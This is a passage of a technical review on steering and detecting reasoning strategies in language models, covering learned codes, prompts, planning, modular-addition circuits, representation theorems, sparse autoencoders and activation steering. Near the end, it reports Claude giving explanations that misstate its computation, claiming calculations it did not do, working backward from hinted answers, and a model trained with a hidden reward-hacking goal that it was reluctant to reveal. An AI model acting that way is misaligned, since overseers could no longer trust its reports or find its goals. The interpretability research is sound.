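The first test used a very small transformer. Given three digits, the model had to pick one as a target and combine the other two to reach it. For 2, 3 and 6, it could write 2 × 3 to reach 6, or 6 ÷ 3 to reach 2. The choice of operator is a reasonable stand-in for a strategy here.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.313 | 0.665 |
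| Correctness reward | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| Correctness and token rewards | 0.390 | 0.897 |
| Correctness reward and KL penalty | 0.908 | 0.940 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model became almost deterministic, so five attempts were no better than one. With the token reward, the model favored different operators for different values of z, and for one value it tried only division and remainders. Each attempt failed more often, because no single operator suits most problems, but the five attempts together solved more problems.

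The last row weakens the case for the token reward because ordinary training with a KL penalty did better on both measures, in a separate set of runs that began with the same model. Adding the token reward to those runs lowered pass@5 at every setting tried. It helped a weaker starting model by about 3 percentage points on average at the best setting. The token reward may be most useful when training would otherwise collapse onto one kind of answer.

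### Results on word problems and code

Shah and colleagues then trained three larger models on 2,000 GSM8K problems and tested them on 500 others. They also tested these models on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, without further training. For each kind of training, the table shows the percentage scores from the run with the highest GSM8K pass@5.

| Model | Training | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@5 | HumanEval pass@5 |
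|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | None | 53.4 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| | Correctness reward | 58.5 | 89.8 | 82.9 |
| | Both rewards | 64.7 | 93.0 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 77.0 | 90.4 | 72.6 |
| | Correctness reward | 84.2 | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| | Both rewards | 78.0 | 94.0 | 68.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | None | 31.2 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| | Correctness reward | 36.2 | 75.6 | 54.3 |
| | Both rewards | 20.4 | 60.6 | 56.1 |

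Shah and colleagues report average gains of about 3 points in pass@5 for both Qwen and Llama. The Llama gain is measured against the average of two ordinary runs, one of which did worse than the untrained model. Against the better ordinary run, the gain is 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and pass@1 is 6.2 points lower. The Qwen result is stronger, with gains of 3.2 points in pass@5 and 6.2 in pass@1.

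The distilled R1 model ended up well below its starting point. It often repeated a word or phrase endlessly, and Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size and heavy earlier training made it fragile. The token reward did not clearly help any of the models on HumanEval.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from z. The best Qwen run had an average token reward of only 0.43 near the end of training, while a run that reached 8.05 had a slightly lower pass@5 of 91.2%. In the Llama run, the average was −0.57, so its responses were by then no more likely under their own prefix than under the average one. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen on the token reward alone, pass@1 rose from 53.4% to 61.6%, although that reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Perhaps training changed how clearly the model stated its final answer, which the checker extracts from certain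 tags or from the last word containing digits.

### Whether z selects a strategy

In the arithmetic task, z selected an operator. On word problems, it mostly selected a style. Shah and colleagues describe the five settings of one Llama model:

- z = 1: chaotic and self-referential (54.6% correct)
- z = 2: clean, step-by-step solutions (75.2%)
- z = 3: a narrative that first repeats the problem (79.2%)
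- z = 4: very long explanations (76.4%)
- z = 5: similar to z = 2 (72.2%)

In a Qwen model, some settings produced answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax.

The sample solutions show the same pattern. In one problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. Under z = 1, the model divides 400 by 4 and by 2, then subtracts. Under z = 3, it does the same arithmetic but first introduces the letters D and R. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, the two solutions would probably count as one approach.

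GSM8K is poorly suited to studying strategies because Lee and colleagues found that few of its problems allow several approaches. Shah and colleagues found that pass@k did not improve when they increased the number of settings to 10 and 20, and they also suggest that many of the problems allow only one or two broad approaches.

The token reward tended to produce differences in formatting or paraphrase. A second reward, based on embeddings, was meant to correct this, but it often destabilized training, and some settings produced incoherent text. The token reward alone sometimes caused a similar failure, because five distinct kinds of incoherent text are easy to tell apart.

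Shah and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, the gain in pass@k has lower and upper bounds that rise with the mutual information between z and the response. One assumption is that the more a setting's responses differ from the original model's, the more its success rate must differ from the original model's too. This assumption fails in just the cases where z selects wording. For example, a setting that makes the model answer in Spanish could change every response but leave the success rate the same.

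### Creating modes and finding them

Altabaa and Lafferty try to reproduce the base model's response distribution, so a strategy they recover should be one the model already used. UpSkill is designed to change that distribution. A model that answers English questions in Spanish whenever z = 4 may almost never have done so before training, so being able to control the model with z is not evidence that the modes already existed.

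One variant, trained with the token reward and a KL penalty but no correctness reward, comes closer to discovery. The penalty, which the main GSM8K runs left out, encourages the five settings to average to the original response distribution, which is the other assumption in Shah and colleagues' proof. If this held exactly, the settings would form a decomposition whose router gives each value of z a probability of 1/5. In this variant, pass@5 rose from 86.0% to 90.0% for Qwen, from 90.4% to 92.8% for Llama and from 70.4% to 71.2% for the R1 model, while pass@1 stayed within 2 points of the original. Training needed no correct answers and did not damage the R1 model. However, a split by wording would satisfy the penalty as well as a split by strategy.

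A prefix can change the procedure a model actually uses if the training data is labelled by procedure. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models on Countdown solutions that used either depth-first search (following one line of calculation as far as it goes) or breadth-first search (extending many lines in parallel). Without prefixes, the models used one method almost exclusively on many problems, even when the training data was evenly balanced. With a prefix for each method and an equal number of attempts per prefix, close to half of the solutions were breadth-first on nearly every problem.

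The benefit was largest when Wu and colleagues trained a separate model for each method. Doing so raised pass@1024 by up to 8% on ordinary problems and 20% on problems that only one of the methods could reliably solve, while pass@1 stayed the same or fell slightly.

They also tried clustering solutions without labels, using the gradient each solution would produce in training. On a mixture of solutions from two teacher models, the clusters matched the teachers almost perfectly (an F1 score of 98.7%). But two teachers differ in style as well as method, so the clusters could reflect either, as could UpSkill's settings.

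### Rewarding unusual correct solutions

A model can also become more varied without any switch. *The Illusion of Diversity* proposes a quantity called effective entropy, which counts only correct responses:

H_eff = −Σ p(y|x) · log p(y|x), summed over correct y

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always writes the same correct response, its effective entropy is 0.31 nats. If it has two correct responses, each with probability 0.3, its effective entropy is 0.72 nats. Variety among the wrong responses doesn't increase it. But two paraphrases of one proof count as much as a proof by induction and a proof by contradiction, so effective entropy doesn't measure strategies directly.

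Training adds 0.0001 times the effective entropy to the GRPO objective. This gives each correct response an extra push roughly in proportion to its total surprisal, so one with 400 nats gets about twice the extra push of one with 200. Replacing this with an equal push for all correct responses lowered average accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points, over half of the method's advantage over ordinary GRPO.

The strategy count compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with the new method and one with ordinary GRPO, using eight correct solutions per problem from each. It covered the 441 problems from a 500-problem MATH test set on which both models had enough correct solutions. The average number of distinct strategies per problem was 2.68 with the new method and 2.31 with GRPO, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). Without equal numbers of correct solutions, a more accurate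 model would have more chances to show a second strategy. The count leaves out the model before training, so the new method may simply lose fewer strategies than GRPO does.

The count relies on distances between embeddings, which Lee and colleagues found unreliable, but *The Illusion of Diversity* reports a precision of 0.88 (the share of grouped pairs that people also considered the same strategy) and a recall of 0.84 (the share of same-strategy pairs that were grouped together). It probably helped that the researchers removed the final answers, clustered solutions only within a problem, and used human labels to choose the distance at which two solutions count as different. They then tested that cutoff on separate labeled pairs. Lee and colleagues' tests were also harder because they included paraphrased solutions.

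Precision also depends on how many of the tested pairs share a strategy, which the study doesn't report. If half do, these figures mean that the method wrongly merges about 11% of the pairs with different strategies. If 80% do, it wrongly merges about 46%.

Training might also change the error rate. The new method favors correct responses that the model considers unlikely, and unusual wording can make a response unlikely. If the embeddings therefore split more same-strategy pairs, the count will rise without any new strategies. The difference persisted with another embedding model (0.31) and among solutions of similar length (0.34), which is reassuring, but separate precision and recall figures for each trained model would be a better check. Even if the whole gain is real, the method doesn't let the user choose among the strategies.

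### Naming a plan before solving

*GuidedSampling* (Handa, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses prompting to vary the model's strategy, without changing its weights. The model first names a theorem or concept that could help with the problem. It then names more, one at a time, given the earlier ones, until it reaches a limit or has no more to suggest. Finally, it writes several solutions with each concept in the prompt. *SkillEvolver* (2026) uses a similar procedure for agents, in which one agent writes a different strategy file for each parallel attempt.

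Handa and colleagues compared this with ordinary repeated sampling on three models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. A larger model identified the main concept in each finished solution.

| Benchmark | Distinct concepts, ordinary sampling | Distinct concepts, plans first | Reported gain in pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3.54 | 3.66 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 6.72 | 7.66 | 11.9% |
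| HumanEval | 2.66 | 3.87 | 11.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 3.25 | 3.81 | 3.1% |

These gains are somewhat optimistic estimates, because Handa and colleagues report each one for the number of concepts that worked best in that case. The largest gain came with the smallest increase in distinct concepts, so greater variety can't be the whole explanation. Naming concepts may also spread the attempts more evenly over the same few ideas, or give the model a useful hint.

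One MATH problem, which requires finding the largest value of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6), illustrates the first possibility. In 892 of 1,000 ordinary attempts, the model used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and Handa and colleagues say these attempts consistently failed. When plans came first, only 77 attempts used it.

Yet this inequality does solve the problem. It gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|, and the same for y, so the denominator is at least 4(x − y) and the fraction is at most 1/4. The model chose a workable theorem but failed to apply it. The theorem's name leaves out the crucial step of splitting the 6 into two 3s. Zhang, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Strategies*, allow for such failures by defining a strategy's usefulness as the likelihood that a given model will reach a correct solution with it. They train a separate model to score strategies on this basis,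 so that the score depends on the plan and not on the details of the solution.

Bad plans can make results worse. Qwen2.5-3B generated an average of only 1.13 distinct concepts per HumanEval problem, and naming them before solving the problem lowered its pass@50. When Handa and colleagues gave it concepts from Llama-3.2-3B, which generated an average of 7.58, its pass@50 was 3.65% better than with ordinary sampling. Planning first reduced pass@50 by 3.28% on a commonsense benchmark, where there are few theorems to name.

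Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a relevant concept doubles this to 20%, and an irrelevant one reduces it to zero. Under the theory, concepts then raise the average success rate of a single attempt only if more than half of them are relevant.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to list concepts before solving a problem. Handa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on correct solutions preceded by such lists. The model's pass@5 on MATH was 60.1%, compared with 44.8% after training on ordinary samples, while pass@1 was almost the same (38.0% and 37.6%).

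### Choosing between a code, a prefix and a plan

The table compares the three ways of controlling strategy.

| | Learned code | Numbered prefix | Named plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Altabaa and Lafferty | Shah and colleagues | Handa and colleagues |
| Source of the strategies | The model's ordinary responses | Training that rewards any difference between settings | The model's own list, or a list from a person or another model |
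| How a user learns what a setting means | By reading sample responses, for each task family | By reading sample responses | By reading the plan |
| Accuracy | Traces stay valid on small algorithmic tasks; untested on ordinary problems | GSM8K pass@1 between 11 points above and 11 points below the untrained model | Usually higher pass@50; lower when the plans are poor |
| Access needed | Model weights | Model weights | Text only |

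Only the learned code is meant to describe what the model does without intervention. On Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark, the same code also selects the same procedure on related problems. A named plan is much easier to understand, but it reveals little about the model's habits, since asking for plans changes how often the model uses each idea. The model may also mention a plan and then solve the problem another way. Handa and colleagues count the concepts in the finished solutions, but these counts don't show how often a solution used its assigned concept.

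For most users of a strong model, the best way to switch strategies is probably to name a plan in the prompt. The best model in Petrov and colleagues' tests nearly always followed requests to use strategies it rarely chose. Wu and colleagues argue against relying on prompts because models often ignore such requests, which was a reasonable concern about the small models they studied. Shah and colleagues say that direct prompting is more efficient than their own method, UpSkill, for getting interpretable strategies. They designed UpSkill for users who don't know which strategies to request, but those users can also ask a model to list its own plans.

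Hand-written instructions would therefore be a useful baseline for any learned switch. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) compares a repertoire of discovered strategies with five hand-written instructions that are the same for every problem. One instruction is to imagine changing a condition of the problem and work out how the solution would change. Shah and colleagues compare UpSkill only with the untrained model and with ordinary training, so five such instructions might do as well as their five learned settings.

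A single setting may also be too simple for ordinary mathematics. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes solutions in terms of a library of 30 strategies and finds that one solution typically combines three to five of them. Giving each combination of just three its own prefix would take 4,060 prefixes. A written plan can list the strategies it combines. Altabaa and Lafferty's continuous code might blend them, but each trace in their benchmark follows only one strategy.

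## What internal evidence shows that outputs do not

A named plan or a learned code can change the procedure a model writes down, but it may still compute its answers differently. Researchers have to examine the model's activations and weights to find out. They have done this in detail for addition, where they know the correct value at every step.

### Two ways to add around a circle

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this kind of addition, called modular addition, with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around a circle, and the researchers concluded that these networks used the circle in different ways.

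In one method, called the Clock, the network adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum, 390 degrees, points the same way as 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

In the other method, the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 fall on this line through the center, and every other sum has its own line, so the line gives the answer.

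An observer who sees only the chosen answers can't distinguish the two methods, because both are always right. The probabilities may reveal more. If the network uses a single circle with an angle w between neighboring numbers, its score for each possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On the 12-hour face, the Clock's score for the correct answer is always 1. The Pizza's score is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, because their midpoint is the center of the face. Real networks partly compensate by combining several circles, but a Pizza network should still be less confident about some pairs than others.

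Zhong and colleagues measured this with a ratio that is near 0 if the gap between the two numbers explains most of the variation in the correct answer's score, and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these were different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of a more general procedure based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one.

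In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Clock network's activations formed the same disc shape as the Pizza network's, and also depended on the gap between the two numbers. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

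Researchers with full access to very small networks still disagree about whether two of them use the same algorithm. They disagree partly about the level of description, which also determines whether left-to-right and pairwise addition count as one strategy or two. Whichever level they choose, a network that had memorized all 3,481 sums could give exactly the same probabilities as one that calculated them, so outputs alone might not distinguish the two.

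### An explanation that doesn't match the calculation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they influence one another. One path put the sum at roughly 92. A parallel path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

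When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn mental arithmetic without a guide.

The model wrote this explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. Steps written before the answer can help, because the network can use them as it continues. In one such case, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, taking the square root of 64, as the written reasoning suggested. In another, the model had to find the cosine of a large number. It wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one. When they hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find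 steps that would lead to it. A method that uses only the text could easily classify all of these as ordinary calculation.

The internal evidence is also incomplete. Even on short prompts, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, so the missing cosine calculation could have happened in a part the method doesn't cover. At the time, researchers also needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

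Internal and behavioral tests together don't always identify the algorithm a model uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses both to decide which of several candidate explanations best fits how models compare quantities. The researchers caution that their methods "do not uniquely identify" the algorithm, and they can't rule out that the models compute the comparison exactly.

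### What exact probabilities determine

Outputs do determine something about a network's internal representations. The final layer of a language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x). Each possible next token y also has a vector, g(y), and the model computes its probability as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Different vectors can give the same probabilities. If f(x) is (1, 2) and g(y) is (3, 1), the token's score is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Doubling the first coordinate of every f(x) and halving the first coordinate of every g(y) leaves every score unchanged.

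Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate a theorem that limits this freedom. If two models give the same probability to every token after every possible text, and one of them meets a diversity condition, then their final representations f and f′ are the same apart from a linear change of coordinates. That is, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x.

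The diversity condition requires the vectors to vary in every dimension. If the space has M dimensions, there must be M texts whose vectors, measured from a reference text, are linearly independent, and the same must hold for M tokens. Suppose the third coordinate of g(y) is the same for every token. Changing the third coordinate of f(x) then shifts every token's score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The outputs would therefore be the same whether that coordinate of f(x) recorded the strategy perfectly or held no information at all. Language models usually meet the condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions.

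But the theorem covers only the final representation, not how the network computes it. The network could compute f by adding angles, taking midpoints or looking up a table.

The theorem also requires the two models' probabilities to match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence is not enough. Suppose two image classifiers each give a picture of a cat a 99.99% probability of being a cat. One gives "dog" 0.009% and "truck" 0.001%, and the other reverses these. The KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but the first model represents the picture as much closer to a dog than to a truck, and the second does the opposite. In the proof, the models become more and more confident, so their KL divergence shrinks to zero, while their representations stay fixed and unrelated by any linear map. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantially different representations in real image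 classifiers that performed about equally well.

This matters for Altabaa and Lafferty's method because its fidelity guarantee is a bound on KL divergence. A decomposition could reproduce the base model's responses almost perfectly and still represent them differently. In practice the difference may be small, since the generator starts as a copy of the base model. Nielsen and colleagues also define a log-probability distance that, when small, guarantees similar representations. But that distance includes differences on unlikely tokens, whose log-probabilities commercial interfaces often leave out.

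### Whether the final representation contains the strategy

If the outputs determine the final representation, one might hope to find the strategy there. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as topic or tone, generate both the text so far and the next token. Under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c|x)] + b

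The bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts, given the text. If strategy is one of the concepts, the final representation contains linear information about how likely each strategy is. This would help explain why linear probes detected the strategy on Altabaa and Lafferty's benchmark.

Besides diversity, the approximation requires the text and next token together to nearly determine the concepts. It also requires two regularity conditions, which limit how much the probabilities of the concepts can change from one token to another. If these conditions fail, the formula has an extra error term that may be large.

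The approximation is least reliable at the start of a solution, before the model has committed to a strategy, which is also when a hidden plan would be most interesting. When the model is adding 3, 7, 2 and 8, for example, an opening 3 leaves left-to-right and pairwise addition equally likely, so the text does not yet determine the strategy. The theory also assumes that the concepts, c, account for every connection between the text and the next token. After "3+7=", the next token depends on the numbers 3 and 7, so c would have to include those numbers as well as the strategy.

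Similarity between representations also does not imply similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 models on 800 reasoning problems. Their representations were most alike on problems where reasoning failed, and the similarity collapsed once the models began generating their responses. Some of the information the models shared had no causal role in their answers.

### Identifying concepts in activations

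An investigator with access to activations still has to work out what they mean. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large collection. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one concept.

Nothing guarantees this in general. Liu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) that many different mixtures of concepts can produce the same representations. Preferring sparse solutions narrows the choice, but with limited data several sparse solutions may fit equally well, including some that capture noise. A similar problem arose earlier in decomposing a response distribution, where strategy and length fitted the outputs equally well.

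*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) obtains a guarantee by using pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. Nobody has to label which concepts differ. The autoencoder learns to describe the difference between the model's activations on the two texts with as few changes as possible.

The four equally likely traces from earlier (A short, A long, B short and B long) show how internal evidence can help. Suppose the network's activations represent strategy along one direction and length along another. The four traces form six pairs, of which two differ only in strategy, two only in length and two in both. Describing these differences by strategy and length takes an average of 1.33 changes per pair. If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, the four pairs that differ in one property need two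 changes each and the two that differ in both need one, for an average of 1.67. The sparsest description therefore separates strategy from length, which we could not do from the response distribution alone. The investigator would still have to decide which direction represented strategy.

This success depends on an assumption about the network. The guarantee that Joshi and colleagues prove has four conditions:

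- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary between paired texts have distinct effects on the activations, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- The observed differences cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For each varying concept, the data include pairs in which it stays fixed, and every other concept changes in at least some of them. The sizes of the changes also follow a continuous distribution.

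When these conditions hold, the method recovers each varying concept up to order and scale, and each resulting direction can change one concept without changing the others. Without the last condition, the method can't separate two concepts that always change together.

The requirement for continuous changes is hard to meet for strategies, because a proof either uses induction or doesn't. To see what can go wrong, suppose the model usually writes strategy A briefly and strategy B at length, so that short A and long B traces each have a probability of 40%, and long A and short B traces 10% each. Pairs with one short A trace and one long B trace are then twice as common as pairs that differ only in strategy, and the sparsest description would include a direction that changes strategy and length together. Joshi and colleagues mention a weaker, more technical condition that is also sufficient,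 but they tested their method on general language datasets, not on proofs or solutions.

### Steering a theorem prover

Researchers can also use a direction in activation space to control a model's behavior. In activation steering, they add a vector in that direction to the model's activations while it writes. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025) applies this method to three 7-billion-parameter models that write formal proofs.

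They began with 10,000 proof steps in Lean, each with an informal "thought" explaining it. For every step they wrote two prompts, one with the thought and one without. They kept the pairs for which the model produced two valid but different next steps. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, and then computed

steering vector = average with thoughts − average without thoughts

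Adding this vector during proof writing makes the model more likely to include informal explanations, even when the prompt has none. The table shows the percentage of the 244 miniF2F theorems that each model proved. "Search" expands the most promising partial proof first, and "sampling" writes many proof attempts in parallel.

| Model | Search, no steering | Search, steering | Sampling, steering | Sampling, random vector |
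|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 26.2 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 22.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | 30.3 | 26.8 | 32.4 | 21.4 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 50.7 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 40.3 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver, more attempts | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.4 | Not reported |

Kirtania and Iyer report that steering improves performance, but the improvement appears only when the steered model also switches from search to sampling. When the steered and unsteered models both used search, steering made almost no difference for Llemma and lowered the other three scores. They suggest, plausibly, that informal text makes the model's probabilities less reliable for identifying promising partial proofs. The table has no results for sampling without steering, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the steering vector.

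The comparison with a random vector shows that the direction matters, but a random vector may just damage the model. A separate breakdown by proof length lists 128 theorems proved with steering and 128 without.

On PutnamBench, a set of harder competition problems, the number of Lean problems solved rose from 6 to 7 out of 657, and the method again changed from search to sampling. In Coq, another proof language, the number rose from 0 to 1, with sampling used in both cases. A difference of one problem could easily be chance.

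Even if the gains are real, the vector doesn't select a proof strategy in the sense used here. The paired prompts differ in whether they contain an explanation, not in whether the proof uses induction or contradiction. Steering did change the form of the proofs somewhat, and they used more intermediate lemmas. With steering, the model proved 83 theorems in fewer than five steps, up from 76, and 8 in more than 30 steps, down from 11. To control proof technique, a researcher could apply the same method to pairs of proofs that use different techniques for the same theorem. The wording would have to be similar within each pair, or the vector might encode phrases like "suppose not".

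### Reading a carry without controlling it

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested whether a known intermediate value, the carry in addition, could be both found and changed. The experiments used three successive versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and finally after RLVR.

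Linear probes could decode the carries from the activations with similar accuracy before and after RLVR. But a model may not use all the information in its activations. To test whether this model used the carries, Dalton tried to alter them. In 2417 + 1325 = 3742, for example, the ones column sends a carry of 1 to the tens column. If the model uses this carry, changing it to 0 should change only the tens digit of the answer, giving 3732.

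None of the methods did this reliably. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions failed. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems gave the predicted answer in 1 of 64 pairs after supervised fine-tuning and 8 of 64 after RLVR. Directly replacing the activations just before the relevant column gave the predicted answer in 0 of 64 pairs.

These failures show that an accurate probe is weak evidence of how a model computes, even for something as simple as a carry. They don't prove that the model calculates without carries, because it may spread them over many components, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

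Wrong answers sometimes contain clues that correct answers do not. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carry errors from wrong digits. If a model answers 3732 to the sum above, it has probably dropped the carry into the tens column. A digit that is 1 too high suggests an extra carry. The inference assumes that the model otherwise adds the digits in each column correctly.

The written steps had a clearer influence than the activations Dalton altered. Dalton gave each version of the model the reasoning that the others had written and asked for the final answer. All three were more accurate with reasoning from the RLVR version than from the earlier two. Dalton also stopped the model from attending to particular written steps. Blocking steps that applied a carry changed later predictions more in the preference-trained and RLVR versions than in the supervised fine-tuned version. Blocking formatting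 or repetitions of the problem had little effect in any version. However, a changed prediction isn't always worse, and the preference-trained version was about as sensitive to carries as the RLVR version without a comparable gain in accuracy.

### When the written trace is enough

A defender of output-based methods can reply that a user who asks for a particular procedure usually wants it to appear in the output, as when a student asks for a proof by induction. A user who wants to solve more problems by spreading attempts over several plans can judge the method by how many problems it solves.

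Dalton's results strengthen this reply because they suggest that written steps can take part in the computation. Anyone who can supply the start of a response can test this without access to activations. In the left-to-right trace, the tester could change "3+7=10" to "3+7=11" and see whether the model continues with 11 + 2. If it does, the model is using the written subtotal. The result is harder to interpret if the model still reaches 20, because it may have corrected the error or computed the total separately.

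The written trace is not enough to audit how a model reached an answer. Anthropic's cosine example shows that a model may not have performed a calculation it wrote out. A bank that has to explain why a model rejected a loan would face the same difficulty, because the model could write a reasonable justification for a decision it made on other grounds.

Choosing among the strategies a model displays is also not enough to remove a dangerous way of reasoning, which may continue after it disappears from the text. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that scored its responses. It was reluctant to reveal this goal when asked, but researchers found features related to the goal by examining the model's internals. Controlling which strategies it displayed could not have shown that the goal was gone.

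Internal evidence helps predict errors on new problems, but it isn't always needed to find them. Two methods that agree on every tested input can fail on different untested inputs. For example, the Pizza method would struggle with nearly opposite numbers. An investigator who knows the mechanism can predict where to look, but one who doesn't can still find many such failures by testing more inputs.

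In audits, internal methods are currently better at showing that a computation is present than that it is absent. If researchers find a feature and changing it alters the answer as predicted, they have good evidence that the network uses it. If they find nothing, the computation may still be in the part of the network their method missed.
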